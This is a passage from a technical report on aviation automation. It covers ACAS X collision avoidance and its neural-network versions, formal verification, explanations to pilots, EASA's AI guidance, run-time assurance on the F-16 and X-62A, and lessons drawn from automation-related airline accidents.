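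where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ follows, and the last term is the cost of the best action from there on. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time. It stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation from its sensors, looks up the costs and takes the cheapest action.

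An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the timing. A near collision costs 1 and an advisory costs 0.01. Thirty seconds before two aircraft meet, an immediate advisory would leave a collision risk of 0.001, for a total cost of 0.011. The computer could instead wait five seconds. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the aircraft will separate by themselves, leaving a risk of 0.001. Otherwise an advisory follows, with a risk of 0.004 because it comes later. Waiting costs

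0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.004) = 0.0036

which is a third as much, so the computer waits. It would issue the advisory at once only if the chance of natural separation were below about 23%. That chance depends on a model of other aircraft's behaviour and appears nowhere on the pilot's display. A pilot can learn a rule about seconds to closest approach, but no such simple rule exists for the optimised table.

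### What pilots meet in service

The designers of ACAS X made it look familiar by keeping the same advisories, displays and general training as TCAS, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. EASA regards only the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as shown to be equivalent to the latest TCAS for European airspace.

The largest comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS is the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. It used a model built from radar data to simulate close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS. It improved safety by 16% to 24% when both pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one did not.

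Some of the report's smaller findings matter more for predictability. TCAS issued an order in 97% of very close encounters, and ACAS Xa in 85%. A pilot who expects an order whenever another aircraft comes very close would be wrong five times as often with ACAS Xa. In these encounters without an order, the aircraft closed on each other very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety. But a crew watching a nearby aircraft with no advisory might reasonably suspect a failure. With ACAS Xa, the traffic advisory also came less than five seconds before the order, or not at all, in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS. EUROCONTROL recommended warning pilots of both changes in training.

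These simulations used a standard mathematical model in place of pilots, so the results do not show how real crews found the advisories. There is less evidence from pilots themselves, and most of it comes from simulator trials of the versions for drones and helicopters. In trials of an early drone version, remote pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to its earliest guidance, including the time to coordinate with air traffic control. Other simulations suggest that pilots who don't respond at all add far more collision risk than choosing ACAS Xa over TCAS removes. A design that crews find strange could therefore add more risk than its better timing removes, which is a good reason to keep the old displays.

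### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the drone version, can also order turns, which makes its table much larger. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's values, penalising errors that would change which order was preferred more heavily than other errors. The network cut the storage from about two gigabytes to a few megabytes and performed much like the table in simulated encounters. Networks of this kind have since become a standard test case for software that proves properties of neural networks.

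The best-known version has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous orders and nine values of the time until vertical separation disappears. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or returns zero. In principle a proof has to cover every pattern of active and inactive units, and there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that considers a unit's two cases separately only when the proof requires it.

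They used it to check ten properties. One was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and coming towards the drone, and Reluplex proved this for the networks they tested. Another was that when the other aircraft is well above or below and the previous order was a gentle left turn, the network either clears the conflict or keeps advising that turn. Reluplex disproved this by finding an input, which ordinary testing could easily have missed, for which the network did neither.

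A proof of this kind covers every input in a stated range, which testing cannot do. But it covers only the properties somebody thought to check, just as simulations cover only the failures engineers thought of. It also applies to one decision at a time. An encounter involves a series of decisions, and each order affects which of the 45 networks is used next. Later researchers have extended the proofs to whole encounters, under assumptions about how quickly the drone turns and how the other aircraft behaves. Most proofs also treat numbers as exact, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors can allow some inputs to violate a property proved for an image-recognition network.

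Because the table contains the right answers, engineers can check the networks against it. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed doing this region by region and keeping the original table wherever a proof fails. Most learned systems, including the camera network from the first section, have no such table.

None of these proofs measures predictability. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still switch orders at points that no pilot would guess.

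### Limiting how sharply the output can change

Designers can make a network easier to foresee by limiting how much its output changes when its input changes a little. In symbols,

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L · |x₁ − x₂|

for any two inputs x₁ and x₂. The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant, and a low one means that similar situations get similar responses. A pilot who has seen the system handle one approach then has some basis for predicting the next.

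The limit also lets engineers use test results to bound the network's output at untested inputs. Suppose the trim-assist network imagined earlier may change its output by at most 0.02 degrees of stabilizer movement per knot of airspeed, and engineers test it every 10 knots with the other inputs fixed. Any speed in between is within 5 knots of a tested one, so the output there can differ from the output at the nearest tested speed by at most 0.1 degrees. If the unwanted two-degree trim in slow climbs occurred between two tested speeds, the test at the nearest one would show nearly the same trim. With many inputs, however, there are again far too many combinations to test this closely.

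Engineers can enforce the limit layer by layer. If each of six layers can magnify a change by at most 1.5, the whole network can magnify it by at most 1.5⁶, or about 11. If each layer's factor is 1 or less, so is the network's. The calculated maximum is often much higher than the true one, because the layers rarely all magnify the same change, so designers may make the network less responsive than necessary. A weaker method, which doesn't guarantee any limit, adds a penalty for jumpy output during training. Siddharth Mysore and colleagues did this in 2021 for a small quadrotor drone and cut its power consumption by almost 80%, because the motors no longer responded to tiny changes in the measurements.

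A smooth network can still be wrong. One that always gave zero as the distance from the runway centreline would be perfectly smooth, but wrong whenever the aircraft was off the centreline. A strict smoothness requirement can also slow the response to a real emergency, where a small change in the angle of attack calls for a large change in control.

Smoothness is dangerous in collision avoidance. When two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, climbing and descending are both safe, but staying level leads to a collision. A controller that moved smoothly from "descend" to "climb" as the other aircraft's height changed would have to pass through "stay level", so the order has to jump at some point. Pilots need an order that stays the same once it has been given, and ACAS X moves toward this by penalizing reversals. Smoothness limits suit functions that steer or trim continuously, while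 a function that chooses between alternatives is better designed to hold its choice.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst had 16 experienced air traffic controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later the controllers saw the same conflicts in disguised form, with advice that supposedly came from a machine. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, so advice that matches a person's way of working does help. But they still rejected their own solutions about a quarter of the time.

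These controllers rejected advice they had worked out themselves, which already matched their reasoning as closely as any explanation could. They may have distrusted the machine, or they may not solve the same problem the same way twice. A fair test to separate these causes would show some controllers the identical advice under a colleague's name. In either case, a pilot who agrees with a system's reasoning one day may overrule it another day.

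Showing more of a system's reasoning has helped in other experiments. In a 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, 30 people chose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, with a software agent recommending one. They chose better when they could also see the agent's reasons and uncertainty, and neither workload nor response time went up, though they had no emergency to deal with.

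Explanations can also persuade people to accept bad advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI recommendations on reading tasks where the AI was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In their review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve the joint performance of people and AI.

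The average can hide this harm. In the illustration below, the advice is right 95% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance by ten percentage points whether the advice is right or wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crews accept correct advice | 80% | 90% |
| Crews accept wrong advice | 40% | 50% |
| Correct advice rejected, as share of all cases | 19% | 9.5% |
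| Wrong advice accepted, as share of all cases | 2% | 2.5% |

The crews do much better overall with the explanation, but they act on wrong advice a quarter more often. If rejecting correct advice only wastes some fuel while accepting wrong advice can destroy the aircraft, the explanation has made flying more dangerous.

In five studies published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 participants work through mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made the answer much easier to check than it would have been without help. A path drawn through a maze is easy to check, but reading a paragraph of reasoning may take as long as solving the maze. This supports the earlier suggestion of showing the evidence next to a diagnosis. The tasks were online and involved no danger or noise, so experiments with airline crews could well produce different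 results.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 publications on autonomous ships, whose remote operators face a similar problem. Operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, when they have the least time to read explanations. Zhang and colleagues propose an interface that adjusts what it explains, and when, to the operator's estimated workload. This is only a proposal, and an interface that changes by itself could be harder to predict.

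### What EASA asks for

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, has the most detailed text on explanations to crews. EASA separates the explanation that engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the person using the system. The need for operational explainability depends mainly on how much authority the system has.

| Level | Example | Explanation to the user |
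|---|---|---|
| 1A | Display that highlights other traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B | Assistant that proposes a diversion airport | Enough to help the user decide |
| 2A | System that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate with it |
| 2B | Virtual copilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate with it |
| 3A | Drones that one person on the ground oversees | Enough to override a decision |
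| 3B | Flight with no human user | None |

Ten objectives then cover the explanation itself. The applicant has to make it clear, relevant and valid, choose how detailed it is and when it appears, and let the user ask for more. A relevant explanation helps the user judge whether the decision was appropriate, for example by giving the system's goal, the data it used or the trade-off it made. Users also need procedures for when a monitor detects conditions outside those the system was designed for.

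On timing, EASA largely accepts the case for predictability. It sees no need for, or benefit from, real-time explanations in time-critical situations. It counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", knowledge from which they can work out why a system acted. It says a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, partly to avoid startling them. But none of the ten objectives requires measuring whether pilots can foresee what the system will do. The paper lists predictability only among the factors that may affect a user's trust.

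These texts are still not binding. The third issue, which EASA calls the last planned under its current roadmap, was open for comment until 12 August 2026. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that it still separates explanations for engineers from explanations for users. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the draft rules of November 2025, which EASA has yet to finalise, include explainability among their requirements, and their strictness depends on both a system's authority and its effect on safety. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA asked only that the level of explanation be "fit for the safety and operational context".

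Rule 25.1302, in both the European and US airliner standards, already legally requires any behaviour of cockpit equipment that matters to the crew to be "predictable and unambiguous". EASA considers the European rule a valid starting point for the lower levels of AI. The rule doesn't quantify predictability, but a forecast test like the one above could.

### With minutes to spare, and with seconds

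Explanations are most useful to people who have time to study them. Engineers can use them to find out that a network has learned to rely on one altimeter, and investigators can use them to decide what to change after an accident. A crew with an hour of fuel and three possible airports also has time to use an explanation. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in an EASA competition. The company says pilots can trace the system's reasoning and still make the decision. With such a system, the crew needs to be able to see, for example, that a recommendation is based on a two-hour-old weather report. Being able to predict the recommendation would help them little, because a crew that could do so reliably would not need the system.

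Pilots avoiding a collision don't have time to read an explanation. TCAS assumes that they begin to respond within five seconds of an order. At four words a second, reading a 20-word explanation would take all five seconds, leaving the crew no time to check whether it was true.

Pilots also have to act predictably for the equipment on other aircraft to work. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, TCAS ordered a Tupolev to climb and a Boeing 757 to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed him. The 757's crew followed TCAS, the aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard died. The TCAS advisories were correct, but they were coordinated between the two aircraft and worked only if both crews obeyed. The remedy was a clear rule that pilots follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, and pilots learn the reason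 for the rule on the ground.

The helicopter version of ACAS X works on both time scales. About 90 seconds before the closest approach it offers optional guidance, and at about 30 seconds it issues orders. The early stage leaves time for a short explanation, and the most useful one would prepare the pilot for the second stage, for example "traffic climbing, expect descend". Engineers could check whether this works by running the forecast test with and without the message. The message would have to be right nearly every time, because a pilot who expects "descend" and then hears "climb" is worse off than one who expected nothing.

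## Automation that limits itself: ground-collision avoidance and learned pilots on the F-16

TCAS and ACAS X issue orders for pilots to carry out, but the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the avoiding manoeuvre itself. It takes full control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but this kind of supervision is the most likely near-term way to certify neural networks that control aircraft. Machine-learned pilots have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, since December 2022.

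### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Often the aircraft is working but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or fixated on a target. Before Auto GCAS, engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate, program manager Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots often got them so early that they ignored them or switched them off.

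Auto GCAS has three requirements in a fixed order. The examples come from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre. The system does not act during refuelling, at very high angles of attack, or when a subsystem it needs has failed |
| 2 | Do not interfere | The system does not act during landing. The pilot can switch it off, or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying |
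| 3 | Prevent collisions | The system acts when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain, and stops once the aircraft will clear it |

The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the computer does nothing if it cannot establish that the danger is real. This restraint can save more aircraft. Suppose one system would prevent 98% of ground collisions and pilots always leave it on. A more sensitive system would prevent all of them if it were always on, but its false alarms lead pilots to switch it off for a fifth of their flying, so it prevents only 80%.

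The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. In 1995, engineers ran a study to decide how late the computer could wait before starting a recovery. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing. The engineers concluded that an alert pilot would already have acted by the time 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery became impossible, so an activation in those last 1.5 seconds does not count as a nuisance.

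### Saves, false activations and trust

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the instructor could not tell whether the student or the computer had flown the recovery until they watched the cockpit recording.

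That was the fourth save since the system entered service in 2014. At the time, the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, but by July 2020 AFRL had counted eleven pilots and ten aircraft saved. A later, undated count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is twelve pilots and eleven aircraft. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

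AFRL publishes these saves without a matching count of false activations in service, so the record shows the system's benefits better than its drawbacks. Engineers adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers after 2010 partly to reduce false activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) still treats them as a problem to solve.

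Hobbs and colleagues also summarise research on what made pilots trust the system. The off switch and the order of the requirements both helped. Pilots could also predict the recovery, because they already knew it from training. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew that it was 98% reliable. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Records of how often pilots do this would be better evidence than one pilot's opinion, but the history of the six earlier warning systems supports it.

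### Run-time assurance, step by step

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance. Its complex controller, the part that nobody can fully verify, is a human pilot, but a neural network could take the pilot's place. Many times a second, the following happens:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed, and simulates the backup's manoeuvre from there.
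3. The monitor checks that this whole path stays within the limits and ends in a state the backup can hold, such as level flight.
4. If the path passes, the command goes through to the controls. If it fails, a switch connects the backup instead.

The check in step 3 is the switching condition. In symbols, the command goes through only if

p(t) ∈ A for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and p(T) ∈ B

where p is the predicted path under the backup, A is the set of allowed states, and B is the set in which the backup can keep the aircraft safe without limit. Being inside A is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time. If the aircraft passes the check each time, it always has a way out. The promise holds only if the prediction is accurate.

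For a dive, the condition becomes a minimum height. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use simplified equations for an F-16 flying with its wings level. If the speed stays constant and the aircraft continues straight until the pull-up begins, the height H has to exceed

V·sin γ·t + (V²/g)·ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

Here V is the speed, γ the dive angle and n the load factor of the pull-up. The delay t covers detecting the danger, rolling level and building up the load. The table assumes a delay of one second and no buffer.

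| Speed (kt) | Dive angle | Load factor | Height lost in the delay (ft) | Height lost in the pull-up (ft) | Minimum height (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30° | 5 | 338 | 467 | 805 |
| 400 | 45° | 5 | 477 | 1,001 | 1,478 |
| 400 | 60° | 5 | 585 | 1,669 | 2,254 |
| 500 | 45° | 5 | 597 | 1,564 | 2,161 |
| 400 | 45° | 2.5 | 477 | 2,527 | 3,004 |

A fixed floor of 2,000 feet would interrupt a shallow dive far too early and a steep one too late. In the second row, the aircraft has to start recovering above 1,478 feet, but pilots would consider a recovery that starts above about 2,194 feet a nuisance. The aircraft falls through that band in 1.5 seconds. If the roll takes half a second longer than the computer assumes, the aircraft needs another 239 feet, which has to come from the buffer. The last row uses the A320's lower load limit, so the recovery has to begin much earlier.

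The check's main advantage for learned systems is that it does not depend on how the complex controller works. Engineers can retrain a network without repeating the safety verification, because the monitor and the backup have not changed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers still need some confidence in the network.

Flight tests alone could not prove such a backup reliable enough. Shapiro reports that AFRL's tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. The camera network considered earlier would need a safeguard that misses no more than one large error in 300,000. The rest of the confidence has to come from verifying the monitor and the backup, which is feasible because both are small and follow written requirements.

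The backup does not always need to be verified. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which an unverified program, which can even be a neural network, proposes recovery paths and a verified monitor accepts only safe ones. If the program fails to find a new path, the aircraft flies the last one the monitor accepted.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 with software that can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023), the US Defense Department's research agency, reported that AI agents from three companies and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory had flown it with a safety pilot aboard. In 2023, agents flew it in simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE* describes these as the first tests of their kind in the air.

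The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The two pilots aboard switched between agents but never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials declined to say how often the AI won. Edwards Air Force Base says only that the pilots never needed the safety switch during the dogfights. Even if none of the 21 flights needed an intervention, the true rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The flights also did not test one fixed system, because the agents changed along the way. The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024).

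In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode along while agents responded to a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, FlightGlobal reported. In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relayed news that AI aboard the aircraft had evaded a simulated missile. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent using live infrared data made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. In April, a parallel programme tested safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. By July, piloted flights and autonomy tests had begun on other F-16s modified for AI agents to fly (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights,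 autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

The most detailed account of a safety limit at work on the X-62A concerns a human pilot. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested software called Guardrails on five flights, while the pilot deliberately tried to break its limits. It does not switch to the backup all at once. It mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

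where h is the margin by which the predicted backup path clears the limit and β sets how sharply the software steps in. Suppose engineers choose β so that the pilot has lost half the authority at a margin of 500 feet. A quarter is then already gone at 1,000 feet.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 while the pilot tried to fly through both. But it stepped in rather far from the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. The load also exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response is more complex than the model's. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, because the model did not include speed and no limit protected it. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

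The results are relevant to learned pilots because the software treats commands the same way whatever their source. They do not show how a neural network would behave while a second controller dilutes its commands. Unless the network encountered that situation during training, it might respond by issuing stronger commands.

### Where the arrangement can fail

The monitor may read the same faulty sensor as the controller it supervises. In the 45-degree dive at 400 knots, a height reading 300 feet too high would start the recovery 300 feet too late. Nothing in that reading would prompt a learned pilot to pull up sooner. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors, or at least a comparison of readings from separate sensors, which could have saved Turkish Airlines 1951.

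Auto GCAS deactivates when one of its inputs fails. That suits a conscious pilot, who is still flying. If a network were flying instead, deactivating would leave it unsupervised. "Do no harm" would then require the system to act, so losing the monitor's data should trigger the backup or alert the crew while the aircraft still has plenty of height.

Limits that are too tight cause needless interventions. These would be particularly troublesome on landing, where Auto GCAS does not operate and a camera network for finding the runway would be in use. An airliner's backup there might be an automatic go-around. On Asiana 214, a go-around would probably have worked until 11 seconds before impact, so a monitor would have needed to order one before then. But if the monitor also ordered a needless go-around on one approach in 1,000, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about one a day, each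 adding to the crew's work near the ground.

Control can also switch back and forth, with the backup pulling the aircraft away from the limit and the network then taking over and heading for it again. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, which engineers call latching. Latching works with a human pilot, who may have woken up or noticed the danger by the time the manoeuvre ends, but a frozen network in the same situation will give the same command as before. After one intervention, the network should stay disconnected until the crew reconnects it, as MCAS should have after a pilot's correction.

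The crew may not know which controller is flying. Auto GCAS notifies the pilot when its manoeuvre starts and ends. Guardrails has no clear moment to announce because its share of control rises gradually, and one aim of the tests was for the pilot to feel no abrupt change. A smooth transition is comfortable, but a pilot could mistake the diluted response for a fault or not notice it. The display should show how much of the command comes from the backup, using words or a gauge that pilots have tried in a simulator.

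### A simpler controller or a person

Run-time assurance builds graceful degradation into a system's architecture. Control passes from the network to a simpler automatic function, rather than straight to the pilot, and the system announces the change. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone design with a separate monitor and backup at each level, from the inner control law to the mission plan. For the camera network, control might pass first to conventional guidance based on satellite and inertial position, then to an automatic go-around, and finally to the crew.

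| | Simpler automatic controller | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Must start while its manoeuvre can still work, often within a second | Needs time to notice, understand and act, which may be a minute or more |
| Information | Working sensors that the failed component does not share | Displays that name the problem and remain reliable |
| Preparation | Verified code and an accurate model of the aircraft | Recent practice without the automation |
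| Situations | Only those its designers planned for | Can also handle some that nobody foresaw |
| End state | One it can hold, such as level flight | A decision about what to do next, and a landing |

Whether a pilot or an automatic backup should take over often depends on how quickly each can respond. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots from 5,000 feet reaches the minimum height in 7.4 seconds. A pilot who needed ten seconds to understand the situation would be at about 230 feet, while the backup needs only one second. A pilot has a better chance in cruise, where a well-trimmed airliner stays safe for a while, but Air France 447 shows that a wrong input can remove that margin.

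The backup is worse at deciding what to do next. It can hold an airliner level but cannot weigh a passenger's illness against the weather at three airports to choose where to land. It may also have to choose which of two limits to respect first. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft heading for both the ground and the edge of its permitted airspace. If the system avoids the ground first, the aircraft may cross the boundary.

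The two kinds of fallback therefore work best in sequence, with the automatic controller flying until the crew has understood the problem. But the crew may never respond, like the silent pilot whom Ganeriwala and colleagues modelled, so a safety case has to state what the aircraft does if nobody takes over. A few seconds of level flight may be enough for a fighter pilot who has fainted to wake up. An airliner with a single pilot would need a backup that can land, because the pilot might not recover.

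## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they apply to learned systems

No single fallback would have saved every aircraft, because the faults, the displays and the time available all differed.

| Case | Triggering fault | What the automation did | What the crew could see | Time available | Remedy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | None. The crew chose a mode, then overrode it | Left the engines at idle | Airspeed, and the label HOLD | 24 seconds from target speed to the last chance of a go-around | Proposed low-energy alert, for new designs only |
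| Air France 447 | Ice in the airspeed probes | Disconnected, then showed guidance to climb | False speeds and many messages, none naming the probes | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | New probes, training at high altitude |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | One radio altimeter | Closed the thrust levers at 2,000 feet | Airspeed, a height of −8 feet and the label RETARD | 24 seconds from target speed to the stick shaker | Reminder to crews, later a comparison of both altimeters |
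| XL Airways 888T | Two frozen vanes | Rejected the working vane and let the wing stall | Falling airspeed | No fixed limit, since the crew chose to slow down | European rules for check flights |
| Qantas 72 | Spikes from one data unit | Pushed the nose down twice | Fluctuating displays | Two minutes of false data, but no warning of the pitch-down | New filter |
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | One angle-of-attack sensor | Trimmed nose-down repeatedly | Stick shaker, speed and altitude alerts, a turning trim wheel | About nine minutes on Lion Air 610 | Two sensors, one activation, a position limit, training |

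False data triggered every case except Asiana 214, in which every component worked. In all the cases, the software that moved the controls followed its written rules. The trouble came from what those rules left out, such as use of a second altimeter, handling of a second data spike, or a limit on repeated trim.

Earlier events had exposed the weakness in four of the six cases in the table. An Asiana instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed, other crews had encountered iced probes, two Turkish Airlines flights had entered the landing mode too early, and a Lion Air crew had struggled with MCAS the night before the crash. Qantas 72 doesn't fit this pattern well because its fault was so rare.

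More time did not reliably help the crews. The Lion Air 610 crew had about nine minutes and never learned what was moving the trim. The Qantas crew had no warning but recovered because the false commands were brief and the aircraft was at 37,000 feet.

Air France 447 and Turkish Airlines 1951 suggest opposite rules for when automation should disconnect. An autothrottle that disconnected whenever its data looked doubtful would probably have saved the Turkish aircraft, but the autopilot on the Air France aircraft did disconnect when its data became doubtful. AirAsia 8501 complicates the usual explanation of Air France 447, because its first officer also pulled the nose up into a stall after the autopilot disconnected, although ice had not blocked his airspeed probes. False displays may have made the Air France pilot more likely to pull up, but pilots can make the same mistake without them.

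### What a sample of accidents leaves out

These flights are known because they went badly, which limits what we can infer from them. Endsley's testimony to Congress after the MAX crashes, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (2019), cites 17 years of Boeing data on aircraft that flew into the ground under control. In 26% of these accidents, the pilots responded to the ground proximity warning late, wrongly or not at all. The data exclude every flight on which the crew pulled up in time, so 26% is not the rate at which pilots mishandle such warnings.

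A better comparison is with flights that had the same fault and landed. Of the fourteen crews described earlier who lost their speed readings in cruise, one crashed. Of the three crews known to have had MCAS triggered by a false sensor reading, two crashed. If the two faults were equally dangerous, there would be only about a 6% chance that at least two of the three crashes were among the MCAS flights. The MCAS fault was therefore probably more dangerous, though the numbers are very small.

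After Lion Air 610, the FAA estimated that as many as 15 more crashes could occur over the life of the fleet, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). The agency still believed that an emergency directive to crews was enough. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches as directed and crashed anyway, so knowing how often a fault will recur is of little use without knowing whether the remedy works.

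Researchers can also recreate an accident with other pilots. Endsley reports that when one team did this for an automation-related accident, 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. That is strong evidence against blaming the accident on one careless crew, even though the true share of pilots who would make that error could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

The largest gap in the evidence is the faults that crews correct and never report. Endsley cites a list of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, but there seems to be no matching count of flights where crews handled an automation problem safely. The nearest figure is from a 2019 NASA report by Jon Holbrook and colleagues, who estimated that pilots deal with some aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Most of those malfunctions have nothing to do with automation, and many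 would be harmless even if the crew ignored them.

Accident records alone don't show how many automation faults crews corrected, a number that matters a great deal to anyone who wants to replace pilots. If automation faults cause ten accidents in a decade, there may have been 20 faults, of which crews corrected half, or 100,000 faults, of which crews corrected all but ten. Replacing the crews with an automatic backup that caught 99% of faults would cut the ten accidents to about 0.2 in the first case and raise them to 1,000 in the second.

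In another NASA study that Endsley cites, crews responded correctly in 86% of emergencies that matched their training but in only 7% of those that did not. Both figures are probably too low, because the study relied on voluntary reports and crews have less reason to report an emergency that went smoothly.

### What automation has saved

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations and gives ten-year average accident rates for each. It omits years when a generation made fewer than a million flights, so the rates for the first two generations are decades old.

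| Generation | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed per million flights | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early jets | 2.45 | 4.48 | |
| 2 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | 3.24 | |
| 3 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 | 0.44 | Turkish 1951, both MAX crashes |
| 4 | Fly-by-wire with flight limits | 0.04 | 0.10 | Asiana 214, Air France 447, Qantas 72, AirAsia 8501 |

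Airbus includes only flights that carry paying passengers, cargo or mail, so it omits XL Airways 888T. It also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause. It classes the 737 MAX as third-generation, despite its recent design, because the MAX lacks fly-by-wire flight limits.

By a rough calculation, the 35.2 million flights of 2025 would have had about 39 fatal accidents at the second generation's rate. Airbus counts three, so about 36 were avoided. The airline association IATA, which counts more widely, recorded 394 deaths in eight fatal accidents that year, or about 49 in each, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. The seven fatal accidents in the two tables killed 755 people in a little over ten years, or about 73 a year, which equals one and a half accidents at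 49 deaths each. If automation prevented more than about 4% of the 36 avoided accidents, it saved more lives in 2025 than the accidents in the tables took in an average year.

It probably accounts for far more of the difference than that, but not all of it. Airbus, whose aircraft made 79% of the fourth-generation flights and which has an interest in the result, also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Newer aircraft may also fly for richer airlines and use better airports.

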